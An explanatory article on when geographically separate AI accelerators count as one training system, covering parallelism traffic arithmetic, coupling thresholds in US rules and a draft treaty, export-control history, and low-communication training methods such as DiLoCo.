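# Which AI accelerators are training together? Coupling criteria under low-communication training

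## What does it mean for accelerators to train one model together?

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A single accelerator has far too little memory for a leading model. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model with 100 billion parameters fills about 200 gigabytes of memory, and that training often takes four to ten times as much. Developers therefore split the work across thousands of accelerators, which exchange intermediate results throughout the run.

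For most of the history of large models, the accelerators training a model were all in one data centre, so people could tell which ones were training together by their location. Location is becoming a less reliable guide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) names OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models whose developers combined several data centres, at distances that neither company has published. Such a training run joins several sites, where a site is a group of accelerators with fast links to each other and slower links to other groups.

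Governments that count, cap or inspect computing power for AI have to decide when accelerators at different sites belong to one training system. The test they use is called a coupling criterion. Whether a criterion works depends on what the accelerators send each other, how many bits that takes, and how long each can wait for a response.

### One step of training

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a set of probabilities for the next token. Training starts with parameters that give poor predictions and improves them in small steps.

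In each training step, the accelerators run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the tokens that actually follow. This forward pass produces the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then goes through the model in reverse to compute the gradient, which lists, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Finally, an optimiser shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A batch usually holds one to ten million tokens, according to Avesani and colleagues. If it does not fit into memory at once, the accelerators process it in mini-batches and add up the gradients before updating the parameters.

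The gradient contains one number for each parameter, so training a model with 100 billion parameters produces 100 billion gradient numbers at every step, whatever the batch size. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so developers cannot run step 500 in one building while running step 501 in another.

Accelerators can train one model together by dividing each batch of text. Each of several groups of accelerators holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The replicas start out identical and must stay identical, so they pool their gradients before any of them updates its parameters. They do this with an operation called an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients and gives every replica the total. Each replica then applies the same update. Engineers call this synchronous data-parallel training, because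 all replicas exchange gradients at every step and none moves on until the exchange is complete.

Accelerators train one model together when each one's results change the parameters that the others use next. Two sites that run the same program on the same text but never exchange gradients or parameters are training two models, even if a fast cable connects them.

### Data, pipeline and tensor parallelism

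Data parallelism splits the batch across replicas of the model. Each replica must hold the whole model, which takes many accelerators when the model is large, so developers also have to split the model itself across those accelerators.

Pipeline parallelism divides a language model's dozens of layers, which process the text one after another, between groups of accelerators. With two groups, one holds the early layers and the other holds the later ones. The first group sends the second its activations, which are the intermediate results for each token, and the second sends gradients back on the backward pass. Neither group needs the other's parameters. The drawback is that the later group sits idle until the first activations arrive. Developers shorten the wait by splitting the batch into many micro-batches and feeding them through one after another. For two stages and 31 micro-batches, a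 formula in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) gives an idle share of time of 1/32.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across accelerators. Each accelerator does part of a matrix multiplication, and none can proceed until they have combined their partial results. Avesani and colleagues count two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. Their worked example trains a small model, with 12 layers and about 128 million parameters, on eight GPUs. The GPUs must complete an all-reduce of about 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. With data parallelism, they would exchange 256 megabytes once per step to train the same model.

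Most large runs combine all three. The usual layout puts tensor parallelism inside a server, where the links are fastest, and lets pipeline and data parallelism span servers. (Models with specialised sub-networks, or experts, add a further kind, expert parallelism, which sends each token to the accelerators that hold its expert.)

### How much two sites must send

The traffic of data parallelism follows from the mechanics of the all-reduce. Suppose M sites each hold a gradient and all of them need the sum. If every site simply sent its gradient to every other site, each would send M − 1 full gradients. A ring does better. The sites form a circle and cut the gradient into M equal pieces. In each round every site passes one piece to its neighbour, and the neighbour adds its own version of that piece and passes the result on in the next round. After M − 1 rounds each site holds one piece of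 the finished sum. Another M − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces around the circle until every site has all of them. By then each site has sent 2(M − 1) pieces, and each piece is 1/M of the gradient:

bits sent per site per step = 2(M − 1)/M × parameters × bits per parameter

Suppose two sites are summing their gradients. Site A sends the second half of its gradient to site B, and B sends the first half of its gradient to A. Each site adds the half it receives to the matching half of its own gradient and sends the sum back. In total, each site sends as much data as one full gradient.

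Better routing among the sites cannot improve on this. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain why with the case of M participants who each contribute one number to a sum. At least M − 1 messages must be sent before any participant can have the full sum, and the other M − 1 participants must then receive it. Network equipment that does the addition itself can cut each participant's traffic by up to about half, but it saves nothing between two sites, since each must still receive the other's numbers.

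Here M is the number of sites, not accelerators. This is the right count only if the accelerators at each site first sum their gradients locally, so that one total per site crosses the long link. NVIDIA describes this hierarchical arrangement in a post about its software for training across data centres. A single ring through many replicas at both sites would send nearly twice as much data over that link.

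Suppose two sites each have computing capacity equal to about 600 NVIDIA H100 chips. One H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, but real training runs reach only part of that. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a range of 17 to 55 per cent for well-known models. At 40 per cent, each site performs about 2.4 × 10^17 operations per second.

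The sites train a dense model (one that uses every parameter to process every token) with 100 billion parameters, and each site handles 4 million tokens per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Each site therefore performs 6 × 100 billion × 4 million, or 2.4 × 10^18, operations per step. A step takes 10 seconds. At 16 bits per number, the gradient is 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes. For two sites, the factor 2(M − 1)/M equals 1, so each site must send 1.6 trillion bits every 10 seconds, which is 160 Gbit/s in each direction. This rate falls between the thresholds of 100 and 300 Gbit/s used in past definitions.

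A common rule of thumb calls for 20 training tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion tokens for this model. The two sites would need 250,000 steps and about 29 days, and each would send the other about 50 petabytes.

The 160 Gbit/s depends on less than one might think. A larger dense model has a longer gradient but also takes proportionally longer per step, and the number of parameters cancels out:

bits per second per site = 2(M − 1)/M × bits per parameter × operations per second ÷ (6 × tokens per site per step)

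The remaining factors are the site's computing power and the amount of text it processes between exchanges. A site ten times as powerful, with the same 4 million tokens, finishes its step in one second and has to send 1,600 Gbit/s, while a site with a tenth of the original power needs to send 16 Gbit/s. Doubling the tokens per step halves the traffic, but this stops being useful past the critical batch size, where more text makes the gradient hardly more accurate and mostly wastes computation. Adding sites like the original raises the traffic per site slowly, to 240 Gbit/s with four sites and towards 320 Gbit/s with very many.

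Sparse models, by contrast, need more bandwidth, because each token passes through only some of the parameters while the gradient still covers all of them. Epoch AI's analysis assumes a model with 18 parameters for every active one, the ratio it takes from DeepSeek's V3 model. On the hardware of the example, with the same tokens per step, such a model would need about 2,900 Gbit/s.

All these figures are averages over a whole step. The finished gradient becomes available only towards the end of a step, so traffic comes in bursts, and a link with exactly the average capacity makes the accelerators wait. Developers shorten the wait by sending the gradients of the last layers while the backward pass is still computing those of the earlier layers. Without this overlap, a 160 Gbit/s link would add 10 seconds of transfer to 10 seconds of computing and halve the speed of the run.

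A slow link leaves accelerators idle but does not prevent joint training. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that major internet providers offer at least 10 Gbit/s in most cases. At 10 Gbit/s, the exchange takes 160 seconds and the accelerators compute for about 6 per cent of the time. Typical home connections upload at around 60 Mbit/s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. At that rate, a single exchange would take more than seven hours, too long for anyone to train this way. Local-update methods such as DiLoCo avoid this problem by letting each site take many steps alone between exchanges.

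### What distance does to each kind of parallelism

Bandwidth is the number of bits a link carries per second, and developers can buy more of it by lighting more fibres. Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, and it has a minimum that spending can't remove. Light in ordinary glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which adds a delay of 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 5 milliseconds over 1,000 km.

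The ring exchange between two sites takes two rounds of at least 5 milliseconds each, which adds at least 10 milliseconds, or 0.1 per cent of a 10-second step. Real routes are somewhat slower. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centres in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart, where light alone would need 10. Cables seldom run straight, and every connection on the way adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, as Ege Erdil explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. But 21 milliseconds is still 0.2 per cent of the step, and even the 200 milliseconds that Dong and colleagues give as the upper end between the United States and Australia would be 2 per cent.

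NVIDIA's trial fits this arithmetic. The company trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, first at one site and then split evenly between the two sites, and reports that the split run kept over 96 per cent of the single-site throughput. NVIDIA was testing its own product and does not report the link's capacity, so the trial mainly shows that 21 milliseconds of delay did little harm.

Epoch AI's analysis considers a much larger hypothetical case of the same method, with 23 sites on a 4,800 km network training a model of 72 trillion parameters. One exchange would take roughly 220 milliseconds, of which 24 are due to distance. The rest is the time needed to transmit the data, even at an assumed capacity of 6 million Gbit/s. The cost of data parallelism at a distance therefore depends on bandwidth, and Epoch AI estimates it at under 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

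Tensor parallelism differs because it cannot save up its messages. In the earlier 12-layer example, the accelerators take about 108 milliseconds to run one mini-batch forward and back, and they carry out 48 all-reduces in that time. If half of the accelerators were 1,000 km away, each all-reduce would have to wait for at least one 5-millisecond crossing, adding at least 240 milliseconds in total. The accelerators would then be idle for more than two-thirds of the time, even with unlimited bandwidth.

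Suppose the model in the 100-billion-parameter example has 96 layers, as GPT-3 did, and activations of 10,000 numbers per token. One mini-batch then requires 384 all-reduces and at least 1.9 seconds of waiting, so a site that divides its step into ten mini-batches would wait 19 seconds for every 10 seconds of work. Better scheduling could perhaps reduce the wait by processing one mini-batch while another is in transit, but each site would still have to communicate about 49,000 Gbit/s, 300 times what data parallelism needs. In practice, developers keep tensor parallelism within a server or a similarly fast group of chips.

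Pipeline parallelism needs close to the same bandwidth between sites as data parallelism. If each site held half of the layers and the two processed the same 8 million tokens per step, the activations would need about 128 Gbit/s in one direction and their gradients the same in the other. Delay matters little as long as enough micro-batches are in progress, since each site can work on one while others are in transit. NVIDIA names both data and pipeline parallelism as suitable between data centres. Two sites can therefore train one model even if neither holds a complete copy of it and they exchange no parameter gradients.

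| | What crosses between the two sites | When | Average traffic per site | Least delay from 1,000 km of fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole gradient | Once per step | 160 Gbit/s | 10 ms per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and their gradients at one boundary | Once each way per micro-batch | About 128 Gbit/s | About 10 ms per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results inside every layer | Four times per layer per mini-batch | About 49,000 Gbit/s | 1.9 s per mini-batch |

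*Two sites of about 600 H100-equivalents, 100 billion parameters, 8 million tokens per step in total. The last two rows assume 96 layers and 10,000 activations per token.*

### Why rules need a coupling criterion

A treaty might require inspection of any training system larger than 1,000 H100-equivalents. The two sites in the example have 600 each, so they exceed the limit only if they are counted together, for a total of 1,200. The treaty's drafters therefore need to define when separate sites count as one system before the limit can be applied.

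Reporting duties have the same gap. Several regulatory frameworks single out models whose training used more than a threshold number of operations. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer could stay below the threshold by dividing one run into smaller workloads and placing them in parallel with different cloud providers. Each provider would see only a modest-sized customer, so whoever adds up the operations has to know that the workloads are parts of the same run.

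The question also comes up in attestation, in which a device issues a signed statement about its own configuration or activity that an outsider can check. An operator might offer such a statement for a whole cluster, for instance that it has trained nothing above an agreed size. If accelerators missing from the list of attested devices exchange gradients with those on it, that statement can be false even when every signature is genuine.

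A criterion for any of these purposes has to pass three tests.

A coupling criterion has to catch joint training. One that misses the two-site run above is of little use, because that run is about the easiest case, with plain data parallelism, steady heavy traffic and no attempt at concealment. A good criterion must also handle pipeline parallelism, slower links, and developers who know the criterion and arrange their equipment to avoid meeting it.

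The definition must exclude unrelated machines. "All accelerators with an internet connection" would cover every joint run but wouldn't help a regulator identify which accelerators are training together. A more realistic mistake would be to group all the accelerators in a cloud provider's building, where many customers' machines share one fast network. Those machines can exchange data quickly but mostly have no reason to. A rule that grouped them would produce reports of giant systems that no one operates, and would hold one customer to limits that another customer has used up. A cluster can also generate heavy traffic without training with anyone else. Avesani and colleagues distinguish the exchange among accelerators from loading datasets, storing checkpoints (saved copies of a model in progress) and routine monitoring, which can also involve large amounts of data.

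Someone other than the developer also has to be able to check whether the criterion is met. This is difficult because developers seldom disclose the relevant facts. Avesani and colleagues find that technical reports on leading models often omit how the developers divided the work, where the accelerators were and what connected them. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and network addresses might reveal a training run split among cloud providers, but expect this to be difficult unless the providers share information with each other. If a criterion depends on something only the developer can observe, the regulator has to rely on what the developer reports.

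Location does well on this last count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI supercomputer as a system on "a contiguous campus" and uses that definition to catalogue about 500 systems from public sources. The definition suits a survey of hardware, but as a coupling criterion it would count the two sites in the example as two systems and all the tenants of one campus as one system. Pilz and colleagues also expect that companies short of electric power may increasingly spread a single training run over several locations.

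## Which connection thresholds have laws and proposals used?

Since 2023, US lawmakers and officials have defined coupling between AI chips by network speed, either alone or combined with location. Three US texts from 2023 and 2024 use nearly the same wording. A draft international agreement from 2025 sets a much lower speed threshold and adds two other ways for chips to qualify as coupled. Export controls on computers took account of the links between processors decades earlier, and their history is relevant to how the newer definitions might fare.

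### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the federal government. The order left the Secretary of Commerce to define a large cluster but supplied an interim definition (Federal Register, 2023). The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", be "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and have a combined theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

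All three conditions had to hold at once. Suppose a company trains one model in two cities, with 60,000 H100-equivalents in each. Each data centre performs at most about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, and the pair about 1.2 × 10^20. The company would have had no cluster to report, however fast the link between the cities, because the machines were not in a single data centre. (A separate duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the accelerators stood.)

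The size condition of 10^20 operations per second is inexact because the definition did not name a number format. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s if one counts 16-bit operations, but about 51,000 if one counts 8-bit operations, which the H100 performs twice as fast.

The order used the same three conditions in a part about foreign customers. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud providers would report a foreign customer's training run only if the model needed more than 10^26 operations and the cluster met all three conditions. A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of its peak, performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. A foreign customer with half that capacity could have done the same training in 58 days without triggering a report. A customer could also have avoided a report by dividing the run between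 two buildings that each fell below the threshold.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have turned the order's demands into quarterly reports. The text in the Federal Register (2024) covers machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. Unlike the order, it does not require the machines to share a data centre. It counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and excludes sparsity, a feature that raises a chip's nominal speed by skipping zeros, but it does not specify a number format for the operations.

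The bureau gave no reason for raising the speed or for dropping co-location. It presented the new figures as updated parameters and asked for comments. A plausible explanation for the speed is that it was chosen to fit common hardware. Ethernet equipment comes in standard speeds such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s, and clusters of H100s commonly give each chip a 400 Gbit/s port. A threshold of 300 Gbit/s covers those ports and excludes slower, general-purpose networks. The bureau may have dropped co-location because developers were starting to train across several sites, but nothing in the proposal confirms this.

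The higher speed threshold narrows the definition, but dropping the co-location requirement widens it. The company with 60,000 H100-equivalents in each of two cities would have had to report them as one cluster if a 400 Gbit/s link joined them, but would have had nothing to report if the link ran at 200 Gbit/s. The bureau estimated that only zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

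The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order behind it. The revocation did not affect the proposal's other legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reports that the bureau's spring 2025 agenda listed the rule under "Final Rule Stage". The listing shows that the bureau had not formally withdrawn the rule, but it is weak evidence that anyone still meant to issue it.

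### California's Senate Bill 1047

The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed that August, kept the federal order's speed of over 100 Gbit/s and its phrase "transitively connected by data center networking". It required a capacity of "at least" 10^20 operations per second, while the order gave the same number without "at least". Like the Commerce proposal that followed two weeks later, it did not require the machines to share a building.

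The bill instead used the definition to determine which cloud companies would have had to question their customers. Anyone operating a computing cluster would have needed written procedures for customers who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, including a procedure for assessing whether a prospective customer intended to train one. A provider whose network linked machines at 100 Gbit/s or less would have had no such duty, even if its customers could assemble enough of those machines for a very large run.

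Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). He objected that it lacked nuance and focused too much on large models, according to ITPro's *California's AI bill is dead in the water*. His veto was therefore not a judgment on the network threshold.

### A draft agreement with three ways to qualify

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed a much stricter definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs and require its parties to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility open to inspectors. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more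 computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s. That computing threshold is about one six-thousandth of the one in the American texts.

Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically co-located.
- They have an inter-node aggregate bandwidth of more than 25 Gbit/s, which the draft defines as the sum of the bandwidth between distinct hosts or chassis, meaning separate servers.
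- They "are networked to perform workloads together", at whatever speed.

The executive order's definition requires co-location, but in the draft it is one of three alternative conditions, so accelerators in the same building qualify even without a network connecting them. Scher and colleagues give the example of three servers with eight H100s each "residing in the same building". A developer could avoid the order's definition by using two buildings, but accelerators in separate buildings would still fall under the draft if they met either of its other two conditions.

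The authors wanted a limit high enough that ordinary people would not break the rules by accident, and they note that their choice of 25 Gbit/s between chassis is faster than internet connections outside data centres. They also wanted it low enough to make it hard to train across several groups of chips that each stay below the limit of 16, but this second reason only favours lower limits and does not lead to a particular number. The authors call the draft's numerical thresholds guesses that need further study.

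The third condition differs most from the American texts because it concerns what the chips do. Two sites that train one model over a slow connection would satisfy it. So would a chat service that spreads its users' requests over two cities, because the chips perform that workload together, even though it isn't training. The draft is this broad because its inspectors are supposed to find out what all sizeable groups of chips are doing.

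The phrase "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" in the definition may be a mistake. Read literally, a set of chips needs no connection, so seventeen H100s in seventeen countries would be a covered cluster and the three conditions would be redundant. But elsewhere the draft allows smaller groups of chips to stay outside declared facilities as long as nobody aggregates or networks them into a covered cluster. This makes sense only if separate, unconnected groups do not count together.

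| | Co-location | Speed | Minimum size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Required | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal (2024) | Not mentioned | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 10^20 operations per second | Not final as of the spring 2025 agenda |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Not mentioned | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | Vetoed September 2024 |
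| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Sufficient | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, or joint workloads at any speed | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Draft by researchers |

None of the four definitions sets a limit on latency.

### Links in export controls

Export controls met the same problem when supercomputers began to consist of many ordinary processors. Until 2006, the United States and its partners rated computers by their composite theoretical performance. For processors that did not share memory, the formula took the fastest processor at full value and added each further one at a discount:

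composite performance = P₁ + C₂ × P₂ + C₃ × P₃ + …

Here P is the performance of each processor. For the second to the 32nd processor, the factor C was 0.75 times the speed of that processor's data channels divided by 20 megabytes per second, with that ratio capped at 1. The factor was lower for later processors, falling to 0.30 beyond the 256th.

Under the formula, two identical processors each rated at 100 scored a combined 175 with channels of 20 megabytes per second or more, 137.5 with channels of 10, and 100 with no connection. A better link brought more of the second processor's performance into the total, so the formula did not have to classify the two as joined or separate. However, exporters were not to combine computers connected only by a local or wide area network. In 2006 a new measure, adjusted peak performance, replaced the formula and added up processors without a discount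 for slow links.

Connection speed was used again in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its rule covered a chip only if it passed a performance threshold and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than memory. The second condition targeted chips suited to large clusters. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions. NVIDIA then made a version for China, the A800, with the same computing performance but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second, which put it outside the rule. In October 2023 the department dropped the link condition, so performance alone could make a chip subject to the restrictions, and added a limit on performance relative to chip area to prevent further workarounds.

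The episode concerns the design of a chip rather than a built network, so it does not apply directly to clusters. But it is the only one of these cases where a link threshold took effect and a manufacturer had a commercial reason to get below it. The manufacturer did so within weeks by changing the one number the rule measured.

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, have proposed chips that can use their fast links only within an authorised group. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) calls this group a "fixed set". A buyer could own several fixed sets but could not join them into one large, fast cluster. The paper's subtitle presents this as a way to exempt chips from export controls.

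Under the other definitions, an official decides which equipment belongs together after someone has connected it. The members of a fixed set are determined when the set is authorised, which would make the boundary easier to check as long as the restriction in the chips resists tampering. Chips in different sets could still communicate over slower connections, so the designers would have to decide how slow those should be.

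### Capacity or actual use

The three American definitions refer to the speed of the network that connects the machines, and the draft agreement refers to the bandwidth between hosts. All four most naturally mean capacity, the amount of data the links could carry. On that reading, two companies in neighbouring halls with a 400 Gbit/s link between them would count as connected even if no data ever crossed it.

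Capacity is easier to check than use, because an inspector can read it off the equipment or the purchase records. Measuring use requires someone to watch the traffic and a period over which to average it. For example, the two sites of 600 H100-equivalents described earlier each send a gradient of 1.6 trillion bits every 10 seconds. Over a 400 Gbit/s link, the transfer takes 4 seconds, and the link may be idle for the other 6. The traffic averages 400 Gbit/s over one second of the transfer, which exceeds every threshold in the table, but only 160 Gbit/s over a minute, which is above the order's threshold and below the Commerce Department's. None of the definitions specifies a period, which is further reason to think that their drafters meant capacity.

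An operator can set a 400 Gbit/s port to run at 100 Gbit/s and later change it back without recabling. The 2022 chip rule addressed this kind of adjustment by also covering chips that could be programmed to reach 600 gigabytes per second. The cluster definitions have no such clause, so an operator could argue that only the current setting matters.

### One link or the sum of all links

"Networking of over 100 Gbit/s" could refer to each link or to the total across all links between two groups of machines. The two readings can give very different results, because network engineers build fast connections by running many slower links in parallel. For example, 160 links of 100 Gbit/s between the two data centres with 60,000 H100-equivalents each would carry 16,000 Gbit/s in total, enough for ordinary data-parallel training at 4 million tokens per site per step. If the threshold applies to each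 link, the data centres would not count as connected, because no link exceeds 100 Gbit/s. They would count as connected if they had a single 400 Gbit/s link instead, with one-fortieth of the capacity.

The draft agreement avoids this result by specifying a sum, but a sum grows with the number of participants. At the typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, 417 households together exceed 25 Gbit/s. Their gaming computers could easily have more capacity than 16 H100s, so under the draft's wording they might form a covered cluster even if the owners don't know each other. Scher and colleagues clearly do not intend this, since they chose 25 Gbit/s to leave ordinary people alone. But they compared the threshold with the speed of one internet connection, while the definition applies it to the total of many. A limit per server, or per unit of computing capacity, would fit their reasoning better.

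The cluster definitions don't specify how to count bandwidth, and whether a link exceeds a threshold can depend on counting one direction or both. Engineers usually rate an Ethernet link by what it carries one way, so a 200 Gbit/s link can send and receive 200 Gbit/s at the same time. The 2022 chip rule counted both directions and added up all of a chip's links. The A100 reached 600 gigabytes per second through 12 links, each carrying 25 gigabytes per second in each direction. A 200 Gbit/s Ethernet link would count as 400 Gbit/s if both directions were included, which exceeds the Commerce Department's threshold of 300 Gbit/s.

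### What "transitively connected" includes

In mathematics, a relation is transitive if, whenever A is related to B and B to C, A is also related to C. Applied to a network, this means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of sufficiently fast links joins them, even if they have no direct link. Under the executive order's wording, every link in the chain must be faster than 100 Gbit/s. The order, the Commerce proposal and the California bill all use the term without defining it, but this reading follows from its ordinary technical meaning.

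A term like this is necessary because a rule that required a direct link between every pair of machines would apply to almost nothing. Servers in a modern data centre are hardly ever wired directly to one another. Each connects to a switch, which forwards data to other switches and servers.

However, the chain can join machines that cannot all communicate at the threshold speed at once. Suppose 32 servers each have a 400 Gbit/s link to one switch, and eight 400 Gbit/s links connect that switch to the rest of the building. Every link exceeds 300 Gbit/s, so all the machines are transitively connected under the Commerce Department's wording. But if all 32 servers send data out of their group at once, they share 3,200 Gbit/s and get 100 Gbit/s each. A definition based on the speed machines can sustain together would classify them differently, but an inspector would need to know the layout of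 the whole network to apply it.

A chain also has no natural end. The executive order's co-location condition limited it to one data centre, though even there it could include a cloud provider's unrelated customers. The Commerce proposal and the California bill left out co-location, so only the speed of the links and the words "data center networking" limited the chain. Large cloud providers connect their own data centres at far more than 300 Gbit/s. If those connections count as data centre networking, a provider's accelerators on several continents could form one cluster. If the phrase means only the network inside a building, it in effect restores the co-location condition, and the company training one model in two cities again has no cluster to report. The Commerce proposal defines terms such as "company" and "AI model", but not "data center networking".

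## How do local updates and compression cut the traffic between sites?

The two sites in the running example exchange a gradient of 1.6 trillion bits every 10 seconds, which takes 160 Gbit/s in each direction. Local updates let the sites exchange less often, compression lets them send fewer bits each time, and the savings multiply. If the sites exchange once every 100 steps and send 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, the average rate falls by a factor of 400, to 0.4 Gbit/s.

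### Local SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest optimiser. At each step it multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. In local SGD, each replica does this alone for H steps, and then all replicas replace their parameters with the average. H is the synchronisation interval.

With H = 1, local SGD gives the same result as synchronous data-parallel training. Suppose two replicas start from parameters θ, compute gradients g₁ and g₂, and use a learning rate η. They arrive at θ − ηg₁ and θ − ηg₂, whose average is θ − η(g₁ + g₂)/2, the same as if the gradients had been averaged first. With H > 1, the methods differ from the second step on, because each replica then computes its gradient at a different point. The replicas drift apart until the next averaging, so a larger H lets them drift for more steps.

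Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that this drift can be harmless. On convex problems, where every minimum of the loss is a global minimum, local SGD converges as fast as synchronous training for the same number of gradient computations, while reducing the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps. For the 250,000 steps in the example, that factor would be up to 500. The proof does not apply to language models because their loss is not convex, so the evidence for using long intervals with them comes from experiments.

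### DiLoCo step by step

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is the best-known local-update method for language models. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted it from a scheme in federated learning, which trains a shared model on many mobile phones without collecting the phones' data. Their two main changes were to have each replica take its local steps with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, and to process the result of each exchange with a second, "outer" optimiser.

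One round works as follows, with M replicas and one replica per site:

1. Every site copies the shared parameters θ into its replica.
2. Replica i takes H steps on its own share of the data, without contact with the others, and arrives at parameters θᵢ.
3. The site subtracts the end point from the starting point. The result, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, is the pseudo-gradient.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients in an all-reduce, which gives each of them the same Δ.
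5. The outer optimiser uses Δ to update θ.
6. The sites start again from the new θ.

The pseudo-gradient has one number per parameter, just like a gradient, and the outer optimiser treats it as one. The outer optimiser that worked best was SGD with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total m of past pseudo-gradients:

m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here α is the outer learning rate and β is the fraction of the running total kept each round. Douillard and colleagues settled on α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. Every site can compute this update itself and get the same result, so only the all-reduce in the fourth step uses the link between sites. At 16 bits per parameter and H = 100, each site in the example sends 1.6 trillion bits every 1,000 seconds, an average of 1.6 Gbit/s.

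Several older methods are special cases of this algorithm. With α = 1 and no momentum, the outer update averages the replicas' parameters, as federated averaging does. If the replicas also exchange only once, at the end, the method becomes "souping", the merging of separately trained models. With H = 1 and plain SGD for both optimisers, it is ordinary data-parallel training with a large batch. A developer can therefore move from fully synchronous training to a single final merge by changing a few settings. Douillard and colleagues tried intervals from 50 to 2,000 steps and chose 500 for most experiments, since shorter intervals improved the model only slightly.

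DiLoCo reduces only the traffic from data parallelism. The accelerators within a replica still split the model by pipeline or tensor parallelism and communicate at every step. Each site must therefore be able to train a complete copy of the model.

### Why the outer optimiser helps

Momentum moves the shared parameters further in directions where the pseudo-gradients from successive rounds point the same way. If a parameter's averaged pseudo-gradient is 1 in every round, then with α = 0.7 and β = 0.9 the first update moves it by 1.33, the second by 1.90, and later updates approach 7. If the pseudo-gradient instead alternates between 1 and −1, the updates settle at a size of about 1.03 and alternate in direction, so successive updates cancel.

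Averaging makes this amplification useful. The replicas train on different text, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, reports that their pseudo-gradients are almost at right angles to one another. Plain averaging over M replicas therefore produces a step only about 1/√M as long as each replica's own, or 35 per cent with eight replicas. Momentum probably helps because it restores some of that length, mostly in directions that persist from round to round.

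Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, measured the effect of outer momentum on a model with 512 million parameters, trained with eight replicas and H = 15. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without it, compared with 2.69 for synchronous training.

The outer optimiser does more than repair the average. When Douillard and colleagues ran DiLoCo with a single replica, which leaves nothing to average, the outer optimiser still sped up training and improved the final model. They hypothesise that Nesterov's correction suits updates that span hundreds of steps. None of these experiments isolates the cause, but they all indicate that the outer optimiser matters.

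### Fewer bits per number

Local steps reduce the number of exchanges but leave each one as large as before. Compression makes the exchange itself smaller. Suppose a model has only five parameters and a replica's pseudo-gradient is

(0.9, −0.2, 0.4, −0.7, 0.1)

At 16 bits per number, the replica sends 80 bits. Quantisation replaces each number with the nearest value from a short list, so that the replica needs to send only the value's place in the list. A 4-bit code allows 16 values. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, used one bit for the sign and three for the exponent, so that each possible magnitude is twice the one below it. With magnitudes of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, the vector becomes

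(1, −0.25, 0.5, −0.5, 0.125)

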